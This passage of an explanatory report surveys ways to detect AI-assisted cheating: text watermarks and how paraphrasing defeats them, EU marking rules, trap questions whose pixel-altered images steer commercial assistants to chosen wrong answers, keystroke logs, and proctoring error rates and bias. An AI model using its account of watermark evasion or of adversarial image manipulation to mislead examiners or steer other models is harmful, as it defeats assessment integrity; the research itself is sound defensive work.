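Google tested this on live users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and compared about 20 million responses. The rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both slightly favoured the watermarked model. This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers worse, but the live test didn't measure detection. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on smaller open models, where SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best existing watermarks. Google has since used SynthID-Text in Gemini.

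### Short, predictable and edited text

A short text has too few tokens for the test to be reliable. If 65% of tokens are green, a 200-token passage has a z of 4.2, but a 50-token passage has a z of only 2.1, which occurs by chance about once in 60 tries.

Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that adds up a list of numbers, which a person and a model would write almost identically. Most of the passages their test missed were similarly predictable, such as sports results in a fixed format or near copies of existing articles. When they set aside the most predictable quarter of the passages, the test caught all the rest. A watermark is therefore more useful for essays than for a problem set with standard derivations. Dathathri and colleagues add that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models,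 which makes their text harder to watermark.

Mixing in human writing dilutes the signal. Suppose a student writes 800 tokens of a 1,000-token essay and pastes in a 200-token AI paragraph with 160 green tokens. The paragraph alone has a z of 8.5. The whole essay has about 560 green tokens, which gives a z of 3.8, just below the threshold. Testing each paragraph separately would find the pasted one, but each extra test adds a chance of a false flag, so the tester would need a stricter threshold.

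The most recent figures come from OpenAI, which announced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the watermark test catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. After a quarter of the words change, it catches 17%. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were watermarked AI text of that length and the rest were honest work, the test would flag 80 AI submissions and 9 honest ones, so 90% of its flags would be right. If every AI user changed a quarter of the words, it would flag 17 AI submissions and the same 9 honest ones, and only 65% of its flags would be right.

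Detection can fall this steeply because a watermark usually depends on neighbouring words. In SynthID-Text, the watermark values for each token depend on the four tokens before it, so changing one word also disturbs the next four. If a quarter of the words change at random, only about 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the positions keep their original pattern. Real edits tend to cluster, which does less damage. A long essay can also lose much of its signal and still exceed the detection threshold.

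There is a theoretical argument that no strong watermark can survive every possible rewriting. Suppose someone can keep making small changes to a text and can tell each time whether it is still as good. After enough changes, the text could be almost any good essay on the topic, almost regardless of where it started. A usable watermark has to be rare among good essays, or the detector would flag honest students, so the final version probably doesn't carry it.

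The argument assumes that a series of small changes can turn any good essay into any other, and it sets no limit on how much work this takes. A watermark can still be worth having if removing it takes more effort than most people will make. It would mostly catch people who submit AI text unchanged.

### Who marks text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the requirement applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December 2026 to those already on the market. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

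The code itself is voluntary and explains how a company can comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that companies following the code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Short exam answers can therefore go unmarked. In November the European Commission (2026) listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The list didn't include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

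A company that has signed the code may not yet watermark all its products. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes major providers adding text watermarks in August, but OpenAI didn't announce its own until October. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's watermark covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU. Outside the EU, only business customers and developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can switch it on, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026). ChatGPT may therefore watermark its text for a student in Paris but not for one in Boston.

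One good unmarked model is enough to defeat the purpose of watermarking in an exam. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed that any unmarked models would be much weaker than the marked one, and pointed out that someone with an equally strong unmarked model wouldn't need the marked one. That assumption is especially weak for coursework, because a first-year essay doesn't require the strongest model available. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking needs coordination between providers and is hard to enforce on open models, which people run on their own computers.

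If 60% of AI essays came from services that watermark their text and the test caught 80% of those, it would catch 48% of all AI essays. That share would probably fall once students learned which services use watermarks, because students who want to hide their AI use would have a reason to switch to other services. The remaining watermarked essays would then come increasingly from students who use AI openly.

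Many examiners may also be unable to run the test themselves and may have to ask someone else to check a suspicious essay. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code allows only specialists to access watermark detection for free-form text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is opening its detector to researchers first. There is good reason to limit access, because anyone who can query a detector freely can find out which edits defeat it.

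From 2 February 2027, the code requires companies to make their detectors work together, so that a tester doesn't have to run each one separately. Checking an essay against many detectors could increase the risk of a false flag. If ten companies each accept a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, an essay written without AI has a 9.6% chance of being flagged at least once. A university would need to combine the results under one stricter threshold.

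### What a mark can establish

Even a watermark that never failed would show only that a model produced some of the wording, not whether the rules allowed this or whether the student worked with the model or handed it the task. Like an ordinary detector, watermark detection can flag an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot translated, and miss one that a student wrote from a chatbot's outline.

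Light proofreading is less of a problem. Garina notes that the Commission's draft guidelines left spellchecking and grammar correction outside the marking duty. Even if the company does apply a mark, it should be weak when a chatbot is asked to fix only the grammar, because the chatbot chooses few of the words. But if the student asks it to make the paragraph "sound better", the chatbot can choose many of the words, and the mark could be much stronger.

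Even when z is very high, an assessor therefore needs to ask about the rules and talk with the student. Dathathri and colleagues also warn of spoofing, in which someone puts a company's watermark in text that its model didn't write. An honest student could then be accused because of a forged watermark.

### Questions that set a trap

A trap question needs no cooperation from AI companies. In a simple one, the examiner hides an instruction in the assignment, perhaps in white text, asking for an odd detail. If a student pastes the whole page into a chatbot and hands in the result, the detail may appear in the essay. This catches only students who don't read what they submit, and it is hard to estimate the error rate of a judgment based on a single strange sentence.

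In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested a version with calculated error rates. They wanted AI assistants to give particular wrong answers that people seldom choose. One such answer is weak evidence, but a student who gives many of them has probably copied from an assistant. Correct answers aren't evidence of copying, because well-prepared students give them too.

The researchers took 300 multiple-choice questions with pictures from three AI benchmarks and randomly chose one wrong option for each. They then made small changes to each picture's pixels until six open models tended to choose that option. Finally, they showed the altered questions to six commercial assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

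Most of the alterations failed. On questions an assistant had previously answered correctly, the altered picture produced the chosen wrong answer in about 8% of cases on the most susceptible benchmark and 2% on the least. The alterations that did work usually worked repeatedly, so the researchers could discard most of the questions and build a 20-question assignment from the reliable ones.

They asked each assistant each of these questions 30 times. If an assistant gave the chosen answer every time, its true rate of giving that answer was at least 90%, with 95% confidence. For each question, five researchers with teaching experience also estimated how often an honest student would choose that answer, and the study used the highest estimate.

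The test combines the rates at which the assistant and honest students give the trap answer. Suppose the assistant gives it 90% of the time and an honest student gives it 10% of the time. Each match then multiplies the odds of copying by 9, and each non-match divides them by 9. If honest students give the trap answer 50% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.8. The estimates of student behaviour therefore matter a great deal, as the results show. The table gives the share of honest students wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of those who copy the assistant throughout.

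| Assistant | Used to build the assignment | Honest students flagged, using teachers' estimates | Honest students flagged, assuming a 50% chance of each trap answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 0.0001% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 0.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | No | 26% | 26% |

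Based on the teachers' estimates, a test for all three assistants used to build the assignment would flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. If 1% of students copied throughout, at least 93% of the flags would be correct. Under the more cautious 50% assumption, the false-positive rate could reach 2%, and as few as 32% of the flags might be correct.

No students took the assignment, so these error rates are calculated from a model of student behaviour, not observed. The model also treats answers to different questions as independent, but students who learned the same misconception in the same lecture might make several of the same mistakes. Braun and colleagues reply that a shared misconception is unlikely to match randomly chosen wrong options across varied questions. That is plausible, but checking it would require answers from supervised students.

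The 95% detection rate also depends on the test conditions. The researchers always used the same prompt, which asked for only the letter of the correct option, while students phrase requests differently and often ask for an explanation. The rate also assumes that a student copies most of the assignment without checking it. The poor results for GPT-5.4 show that an assignment built for some assistants can fail on another from the same company, and any model update may require new measurements. The researchers also hadn't tested whether the alterations survive printing and photographing.

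Building such an assignment is a job for specialists. The final round of queries cost only about $7, but the team also needed a large pool of suitable questions and the computing power to alter the pictures. Its 300 questions were enough for only two separate assignments that met a looser 1% limit on false flags. As models become harder to fool, the same pool will yield fewer usable questions. Braun and colleagues say a match should lead to a review and is not proof on its own.

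The alterations may also affect honest students. Three people compared the original and altered pictures and judged the content the same in 92.8% of cases, but they were unsure in 5.2% and saw a difference in 2.1%. The study did not test two other risks. A student with low vision might find the altered pictures harder to read, and a blind student allowed to use an AI tool to describe pictures could be steered to the trap answers and then flagged for copying.

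Hidden text has a similar problem, because a screen reader may read the instruction aloud and a blind student may follow it in good faith. The examiner could give these students a copy without the hidden text, but would have to know in advance who needs one, and the trap could not detect AI use by anyone who received that copy.

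## Logs of how the work was produced

A process log is a time-stamped record of a text or program being produced, which an examiner can use instead of judging the finished work. The simplest kind is a version history, which saves a copy of the document at intervals so that a teacher can see what changed between copies. A keystroke log is much more detailed. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, used one that ran inside a web page and recorded when each key went down and came up, where the cursor was, what text changed, and whether the writer had typed, deleted or pasted it.

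Teachers can interpret some of these logs without statistics. Process Feedback's *How to Identify AI-Assisted Writing Patterns*, a guide for teachers who use the company's writing reports, suggests starting with editing time. A 500-word essay with two or three minutes of active editing is unusual enough to ask the student about, although it doesn't prove AI use.

### Composing and copying

Some testing platforms block pasting, so anyone who wants to submit a chatbot's essay has to retype it. Retyping leaves different traces from composing because a writer keeps switching between thinking of ideas, putting them into words, typing and judging the result. Someone copying a finished text only has to type and do a little checking for slips.

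Crossley and colleagues measured how writing an essay differs from retyping one. Before ChatGPT's release, they paid 4,992 online workers to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes on a question from an old American college admissions test. They chose 500 of the better essays and paid other workers to retype them word for word. On average, the two groups' logs differ a great deal.

| Average per essay | Composed | Retyped |
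|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (counting those over 0.2 seconds) | 1.6 s | 0.75 s |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Finished text as a share of everything typed | 82% | 95% |

People who were composing paused where they had to plan, typed in short bursts, and went back to add text. People who were copying worked from beginning to end and paused more often in the middle of words, probably because they could hold only a little of the source in memory before looking at it again.

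A classifier trained on 70% of these logs correctly classified 99% of the remaining 300. An earlier experiment reached only 78% accuracy on much shorter texts (a copied fable and some emails). Crossley and colleagues contradict themselves on whether one or two of the three errors were honest essays wrongly flagged, so the false-positive rate was about 0.7% or 1.3%. The test included only about 150 honest essays, so the true rate could be as high as 4%.

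The writers presumed honest whom the classifier labelled as copiers had hardly revised, and one had deleted nothing. They may have planned carefully and typed fluently, or they may have used GPT-3, which was already available, in which case the classifier was right. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025) summarises other research that found a group of "linear" writers who mostly just produce text, so this kind of error is probably not due to chance.

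The 99% figure comes from favourable conditions. The copiers were told to copy exactly and had no reason to hide it, and everyone worked in a single sitting. The copiers also retyped essays written by humans, not AI, but that matters less because the classifier doesn't use the wording. For the same reason, this method shouldn't get worse each time a new model comes out, whereas text detectors can.

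### Results from large tests

*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) reports that ETS researchers used the same signal to distinguish copying from drafting, with over 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment and over 90% in data from a large-scale assessment. Some loss of accuracy outside the laboratory is to be expected. These overall figures don't show how many of the errors were missed copiers and how many were honest writers wrongly flagged.

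Duolingo uses a similar model in its online English test, which people take at home. The company sets the threshold so that the model flags an estimated 1% of people who aren't copying. A human reviewer then watches the recording of each flagged session and decides whether to uphold the flag.

Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested how well reviewers catch mistaken flags. They took 170 sessions that the model had not flagged and in which reviewers had found nothing wrong, falsely marked them as suspected copying, and put them into the normal review queue. Reviewers rejected only 50% of the fake flags. Duolingo then removed "irregular typing patterns" from the guidelines' list of things to look for, added the presence of an outside resource to that list, and told reviewers to uphold a flag only if they saw suspicious behaviour. In a second round with 170 new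 sessions, reviewers rejected 71% of the fake flags.

At those rates, 10,000 honest test takers would produce about 100 false flags, and reviewers would uphold 50 of them under the old guidelines and 29 under the new ones. Reviewers could uphold more false flags in practice, because Belzak and colleagues attached their fake flags to sessions with ordinary typing, while a session that the model flags by mistake presumably contains typing that looks odd to a person.

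The reviewers also treated nationalities differently. In the first round, they rejected 68% of fake flags on American, Canadian and French test takers, but only 18% of those on Chinese test takers and 40% of those on Indian test takers. After the revision, they rejected 87%, 71% and 58%, respectively. Each group had between 15 and 30 people, so the percentages are rough, but the first-round gap between Western and Chinese test takers is too large to be due to chance. Belzak and colleagues suggest that part of the cause may be a mismatch between the reviewers, most of whom are in the Americas and Europe, and the people they review.

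Under the new guidelines, reviewers rejected 13% of the model's genuine flags, up from 9%. Nobody knows how many of the flagged people had copied, so the increase could mean more missed cheating, fewer wrongful accusations or both.

### Typing as proof of identity

Typing rhythm also varies from person to person, so an examiner can use it to check whether the right person is at the keyboard. In *Benchmark Keystroke Biometrics Accuracy From High-Stakes Writing Tasks*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2021) at ETS took two essays from each of 3,110 people who had sat a test twice, and compared these pairs with 3,110 pairs by different people. Hao and Fauss report that the best classifier had an equal error rate of 4.7%, meaning that at the threshold where both error rates are equal, it wrongly rejects 4.7% of same-person pairs and wrongly accepts 4.7% of different-person pairs. The equal error rate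 for fingerprints is about 0.2%.

If one test taker in 100 were an impostor, only about 17% of the flags at that threshold would be correct. Typing can therefore support other identity checks but can't replace them. In a smaller setting, *Behavioral Biometrics for Remote Exam Integrity* reports that single methods caught 67% to 83% of cheating cases with no false positives.

Comparing each essay with the student's own earlier logs is difficult because students type and revise differently from task to task. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, a study of school writing portfolios, found that most keystroke measures vary widely within one student, and that only a few word-level timings, which are the measures that identify a person, were even moderately stable. How much someone revises is better evidence of composing, but it depends on the assignment. A student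 who revised heavily in October and barely at all in November may have had an easier question in November.

An identity check also does not detect a student typing out a chatbot's answer, because the right person is at the keyboard throughout.

### New writers and paraphrased answers

Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried a harder problem in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*. Students answered questions on their own, then either retyped or paraphrased ChatGPT's answers. The researchers report F1 scores between 64% and 96% for writers and texts that were not in the detectors' training data.

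F1 combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of flags that are right, and recall, R, is another name for the detection rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. It also depends on how common cheating is in the test data, because precision does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of assisted essays and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half the essays are assisted, its F1 is 90%. If one in twenty is assisted, only 32% of its flags are right and its F1 falls to 47%, although the detector is no worse. On an evenly split test, a program that flags every essay gets an F1 of 67%, so a score of 64% is close to useless.

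Two of the three detectors were worse at detecting paraphrasing than retyping, scoring 90% to 91% on retyped answers but about 76% on paraphrased ones. The third, a neural network, did better on paraphrased answers (87%) than on retyped ones (82%). All three were unreliable when the researchers trained them on some collections of typing data and tested them on others, with F1 scores from 54% to 88%. A university that bought such a detector would also be using it on data unlike its training data, since the students, keyboards and assignments would all be different.

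Roh and colleagues found much the same with 69 students writing in Korean. Their best classifier correctly identified every retyped answer, 83% of paraphrased ones and 95% of honest ones. It misclassified the other 5% of honest answers, an error rate far too high for routine use. When classifiers were trained on simple questions and tested on demanding ones, or the reverse, those that relied on fine key timing fell below 72% accuracy, while those that used pauses, bursts and revisions stayed between 81% and 87%.

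Rajesh Kumar, who worked on both studies, doesn't think the method is ready to decide misconduct cases by itself, according to Bucknell University, where he teaches.

### Delegation and collaboration

All of these studies concern whether a person composed a text or took it from somewhere else. Many courses now allow some AI use, so their examiners need to separate students who worked with a chatbot from those who handed it the whole task. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) tested whether process logs can separate these two groups, in programming as well as writing.

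The researchers used existing data on writing and programming. The writing data came from 1,447 sessions in which 63 paid writers produced stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The researchers classed the 194 sessions in which the writer accepted fewer than three suggestions as minimal AI use, and the other 1,253 as collaborative. The programming data consisted of 219 traces of people doing short coding tasks, 88 without AI and 131 with it. Each trace was a series of snapshots of the code taken every 15 to 45 seconds, much like a version history, rather than a keystroke log.

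AI text tends to appear in larger pieces than text people type. Accepted suggestions averaged 68 characters, compared with 36 for the writers' own bursts of typing. In programming, intervals that included AI help added 188 characters, compared with 51 for those that didn't. As a check, the researchers examined 1,331 traces from a 2019 programming course, when students could not have used AI, and found that only 0.2% contained a single insertion of more than 100 characters.

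None of the data included anyone who had pasted in a whole AI answer and tidied it up, so Davalos and Zhang simulated 400 writing sessions in which one to three pasted blocks made up 90% to 98% of the document. The simulated student then read through the document and changed 3% to 12% of the characters, at a pace taken from a real writer. They built 150 programming traces on the same principle. They then used a classifier to sort all the sessions into three groups, using only features in the log, such as the size of the largest burst and the share of text deleted.

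| | Writing | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for simulated delegation | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| F1 for collaborative use | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| F1 for minimal or no AI use | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| Real sessions misclassified as delegation | 1 of 1,447 (0.07%) | 1 of 219 (0.46%) |

The classifier separated delegated work almost perfectly. It scored 94% on collaborative writing, but most of the real sessions were collaborative, so a program that labelled every one of them collaborative would score 93%. In programming, the same program would score 75%, which is higher than the classifier's score. The logs therefore contained little usable evidence of ordinary AI help.

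Davalos and Zhang consider this desirable, because students who use AI as permitted shouldn't be flagged. That is true where the rules allow AI, but in an assessment meant to measure unaided skill, any collaboration with AI is undisclosed assistance, and this method would miss nearly all of it.

*Chatbots are undermining crowdsourced research in the behavioral sciences* (Asher, Gold, Chen and Carvalho, 2026) describes a screening tool already in use that has the same weakness. As Davalos and Zhang note, the paper reports that the tool misses people who mix their own writing with AI text.

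The logs also recorded what people did with AI text after accepting it. Writers kept 93% of the characters, while programmers kept only 14% of accepted code completions intact and discarded 62%. One explanation is that code has to run, so programmers find out quickly when a suggestion is wrong, while nothing forces a writer to reread a plausible sentence. But the writers may just have kept sentences they liked. The suggestions were short, the writers had chosen to accept them, and they typically paused for nearly three seconds after accepting one, perhaps to evaluate it. The two datasets also differ in participants, tasks and methods of measurement. Keeping nearly all the AI's prose could be a sign of overreliance, but it looks like normal collaboration in a process log.

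### What the simulation leaves open

The classifier's near-perfect result for delegation is partly due to how the researchers defined delegation, as text arriving in a few huge blocks. A rule that flags any burst over 511 characters catches 97% of the simulated sessions by itself, though it also flags 1.7% of the real ones. Real students who delegate may do it differently, and the detection rate for them is unknown.

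The copiers in Crossley's study were real people, and Davalos and Zhang cite its 99% accuracy to support their own. The support is limited because retyping an essay and pasting one produce quite different logs. Better data is coming from *NIRVANA* (2026), which built ChatGPT into a writing environment and recorded students' questions to it, its answers, and every keystroke and paste. These records could show how students delegate when they choose to do so.

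The low false-positive rate comes from real sessions, but these were short tasks done inside the recording software, where writers had little reason to bring in text from elsewhere. The writing tool also limited each AI suggestion to about 30 tokens. In coursework, honest students draft in another program, work offline and transfer the result, dictate, or start from a template the instructor provided. Davalos and Zhang list all of these as innocent causes of a log that looks like delegation.

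False flags could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students delegate an essay to AI and the method catches them all. If 5% of the other 980 wrote the essay in another program and pasted it in, the method also flags 49 honest students, and only 29% of its flags are correct.

Detectors of retyping have a similar problem. In one of the datasets that Mehta and colleagues used to train their detector, people in the "assisted" condition retyped texts they had written themselves, as a student does when typing up a handwritten draft.

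Second-language writers may be at extra risk of being wrongly flagged. Davalos and Zhang warn that pauses and bursts differ between first- and second-language writers, and want institutions to measure false-positive rates for each group before using a tool. The warning is sensible, but the evidence is thin, because the Korean study they cite didn't compare the two groups. Often stopping mid-word to check a spelling might make a writer look a little more like a copier, while long pauses to search for a phrase would make them look less like one. Only a test on both groups could show which effect is larger.

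### Who typed and who thought

A log can show that someone typed a text, and perhaps that they composed the sentences as they went, but not where the ideas came from. A student who takes an outline from a chatbot and writes every sentence would produce a convincing log, with long pauses, false starts and plenty of revision, because the student did compose the prose. A student who writes an economics essay in Spanish and pastes in a machine translation would produce a log that suggests they had delegated the work.

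Using AI for ideas is common. In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), 75% of the students surveyed said they habitually used AI in written assessments, and one of the three typical patterns was to use it early on for ideas, sources and planning. A keystroke log would show little of that. A writing environment with a built-in chatbot, like the one in *NIRVANA*, can record a request for an outline, but not if the student makes it elsewhere, such as on a phone.

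Turnitin now offers a writing space called Clarity that logs keystrokes. The software company Evisions objects in a blog post that keystroke logging shows only whether the student typed the text, not whether they understood the assignment. It concedes that a term paper doesn't show this either. But a log can make an essay better evidence by making it less likely that the student handed over the whole task. However, people can forge typing patterns, so even a natural-looking log doesn't prove authorship.

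### Privacy and the use of logs

A keystroke log contains information that a student never meant to submit, including deleted sentences and the time of night they were writing. It is also biometric data. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to identify one person among 1,000. A university that collects logs to check authorship therefore holds data that could identify its students elsewhere.

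Knowing that their work is logged may deter some students from cheating. Roh and colleagues describe an introductory programming course that required students to hand in keystroke logs with their code. The students reported less temptation to plagiarise, and plagiarism fell slightly. Most viewed the system positively, but some felt more anxious or worried about privacy.

Davalos and Zhang propose that institutions tell students in plain language what they record, and let them see the same timeline as the instructor. A flag should lead to a conversation about that timeline, never to a verdict. This would help innocent students, since one who dictated an essay or drafted it elsewhere can say so and may have the earlier file. The teacher could also ask about the ideas, which the log doesn't cover.

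They also point out that their method doesn't need keystrokes. It uses the amount of text added and removed about every 45 seconds, but not the text itself, and any program that saves automatically could record that. This is more private, but such a coarse log can't be used to catch retyping because it doesn't capture the pauses within words and before sentences. An institution that blocks pasting and worries about copied essays would have to collect keystroke logs, which are more intrusive.

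## Proctoring

Proctoring, or invigilation in British English, is the supervision of candidates while they take a test, in person or by camera and software. It can reveal some things that a keystroke log cannot record, such as a phone lying next to the keyboard.

### What each arrangement covers

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) divides online proctoring into three types. In live proctoring, a person watches the candidate in real time. In recorded proctoring, a person reviews the logs and video afterwards. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious events, such as a missing face or repeated glances away from the screen, and a person then checks them. An exam provider can add a locked-down browser, which fills the screen and blocks other tabs and programs.

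| Arrangement | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test centre | The candidate's identity, belongings and desk, and the whole room | Notes and devices that get past check-in |
| Live remote proctor | The candidate's face and voice, and often the screen, with a chance to step in | Anything off camera, or anything that happens while the proctor is watching someone else |
| Recording with automated flags | Much the same, but reviewers can replay it | Anything off camera, and behaviour the software doesn't treat as unusual |
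| Locked-down browser | Actions on the exam computer | Everything else in the room, including a second device |

Records from the exam computer are hard to interpret even when the exam is taken in a supervised room. In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) studied 52 first-year students at a Turkish university who took a programming final in person. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025), which appears to describe the same exam, explains that the software counted how often students selected text, right-clicked or moved away from the exam page. The researcher chose these actions after examining browser extensions that people use to cheat.

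Akçapınar labelled 23 of the 52 students, or 44%, as high-risk. If the label is right, having the instructor in the room prevented very little cheating. But nobody confirmed that any of the 23 had cheated, and people also select text to keep their place while reading. Akçapınar then predicted the label from students' use of the course website in the first eight weeks of term, and was right for 73% of them. Labelling everyone low-risk would have been right for 56%. A university that acted on such predictions would suspect students before the exam started, based on a label that may itself be wrong.

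### How much cheating proctors catch

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know who cheated, and the simplest way is to ask some candidates to cheat. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes such an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The researchers paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam under Proctorio, a program that gives each recording a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Six students cheated, mostly by technical methods they devised themselves. Five took the test honestly but acted nervous, and 19 behaved normally. Staff who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings.

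Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters and none of the 24 honest students. By default, a recording needs a score of 60 to count as highly suspicious, and the highest score under the default profile was 51. The lack of false positives is therefore little evidence that the program is accurate. The staff found one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student.

A university can instead review the recordings with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. Eindhoven University of Technology recommends checking the top 20%. Only one of the six cheaters was in that group. Bergmans and colleagues then adjusted the settings separately for each cheater, knowing who they were, and still couldn't get three of them into the top 20%.

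They concluded that Proctorio's detection rate was very close to zero, but six cases are too few to establish that. If the true rate is d, the chance of missing six cheaters in a row is (1 − d)⁶. That chance is 5% when

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

so at the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 39%. By the same reasoning, the staff's one success in six is compatible with a rate of up to 58%, and the absence of false flags among 24 honest students with a false-positive rate of up to 12%. The limits on detection should be somewhat looser still, because the cheaters discussed their plans with each other and chose similar methods, so they don't count as six independent cases.

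The cheaters were also better with computers than most students and risked no punishment. But an earlier informal test at Twente had found that Proctorio could hardly detect old-fashioned methods such as crib sheets either.

The staff's comments help explain why they missed so much. Laptop cameras showed nothing below the chest, and many of the room scans were blurred or left out the desk. Watching a whole recording was so boring that every reviewer ended up clicking through the moments the software had highlighted. This kind of human review therefore mostly catches what the software has already flagged.

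The largest set of figures comes from Caveon, an American company that sells exam security. Kim's *Caveon Secret Shopping Data Release* describes more than 100 engagements in which trained testers booked real professional certification and licensing exams and deliberately broke the rules. The organisations that run the exams requested these tests. Proctors missed more than 90% of the planned violations, and when they noticed one, they usually gave a verbal warning and let the exam continue.

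In test centres, 97% of the testers got notes or other banned items through check-in, and everyone who did so then used them. Just over half got a phone into the room. In remote exams, 91% used notes without being noticed, and 60% finished the exam with another person in the room.

Caveon has an interest in these results because it sells a monitoring product as an alternative to conventional proctoring, and Kim ends by advertising it. Kim also gives percentages without the number of attempts. The company's accounts differ on where the exams took place. Kim mentions several countries, while Caveon's *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) places them all in the United States. The testers were trained and had nothing to lose, so they were probably bolder and calmer than real candidates. The miss rate for ordinary cheats may well be lower than 90%, but it would have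 to be far lower for proctoring to be a reliable detector.

A proctor could in principle have seen most of these violations. Kim points out that an AI tool on a second device may give no visual sign, so detection rates for hidden AI help could be even lower.

### Whom the software flags

Automated proctoring also flags honest candidates, and it flags some groups more often than others. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined the output of Respondus Monitor for 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020.

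| Average per student | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Most of the extra flags came from the software losing track of the student's face. Women with darker skin received the most. The researchers watched the 298 recordings still available and found no significant differences between the groups in apparent cheating or how much students moved. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to have the light behind or beside them, which may account for part of the gap. The group with darker skin had only 41 students, and the vendor may have improved the software since 2020.

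The recordings also give a rough idea of how well the software finds cheating. The researchers saw possible cheating in 12 of them, and the software had ranked eight of those as low priority for review. It ranked the other four (33%) as medium or high priority, compared with 18% of all students. With so few cases, that difference could easily be luck, since a random 18% of recordings would include at least four of the 12 about one time in six.

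A flag from this software marks a video for a person to review and is not an accusation. At Louisville, instructors had cited the software's output in only three reported cases of cheating, each time as supporting evidence. But students whose recordings get more attention have more chances to be misjudged, and human review is not a dependable safeguard. In Belzak and colleagues' Duolingo experiment, trained reviewers at first rejected only half of the planted flags.

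Reviewers also have biases. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found that proctors were less likely to report violations by test takers of a similar nationality to their own. Gender and age made no difference. Decisions that started from an AI signal seemed less biased than those based on human judgment alone, so removing the software could make proctoring less fair to some candidates. The three researchers say this last finding needs more evidence, and Belzak works for Duolingo, which uses such signals.

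For disabled students, the evidence on false flags is mostly personal testimony. Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 American students with official exam adjustments, many of them for mental health conditions. The students feared that a proctor or program would misread their behaviour, and this worry distracted them from the questions. One said, "when you're being watched, you can't breathe". The researchers also cite press reports of one student whom a proctoring system ejected for using a zoom function, and another whose exam started late because the system had no record of the agreed adjustments.

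The sixteen interviews suggest that surveillance can lower some students' scores for reasons unrelated to what they know, an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. Adding a camera to protect a test's validity may therefore make the test less valid for these students. The interviews cannot provide a false-positive rate.

### Detection and deterrence

Supervision can reduce cheating while catching almost nobody, because candidates decide whether to cheat without knowing how good the proctor is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates would cheat if nobody watched, and a proctor catches 10% of those who try, with no false flags. If supervision deters nobody, the proctor catches 10 cheaters and misses 90. About 9% of the 990 unflagged candidates cheated, compared with 10% of all candidates, so the absence of a flag is little evidence of honesty. If supervision instead deters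 80 of the 100, 20 cheat and the proctor catches two. Only 1.8% of unflagged candidates then cheated, although the proctor's detection rate is the same.

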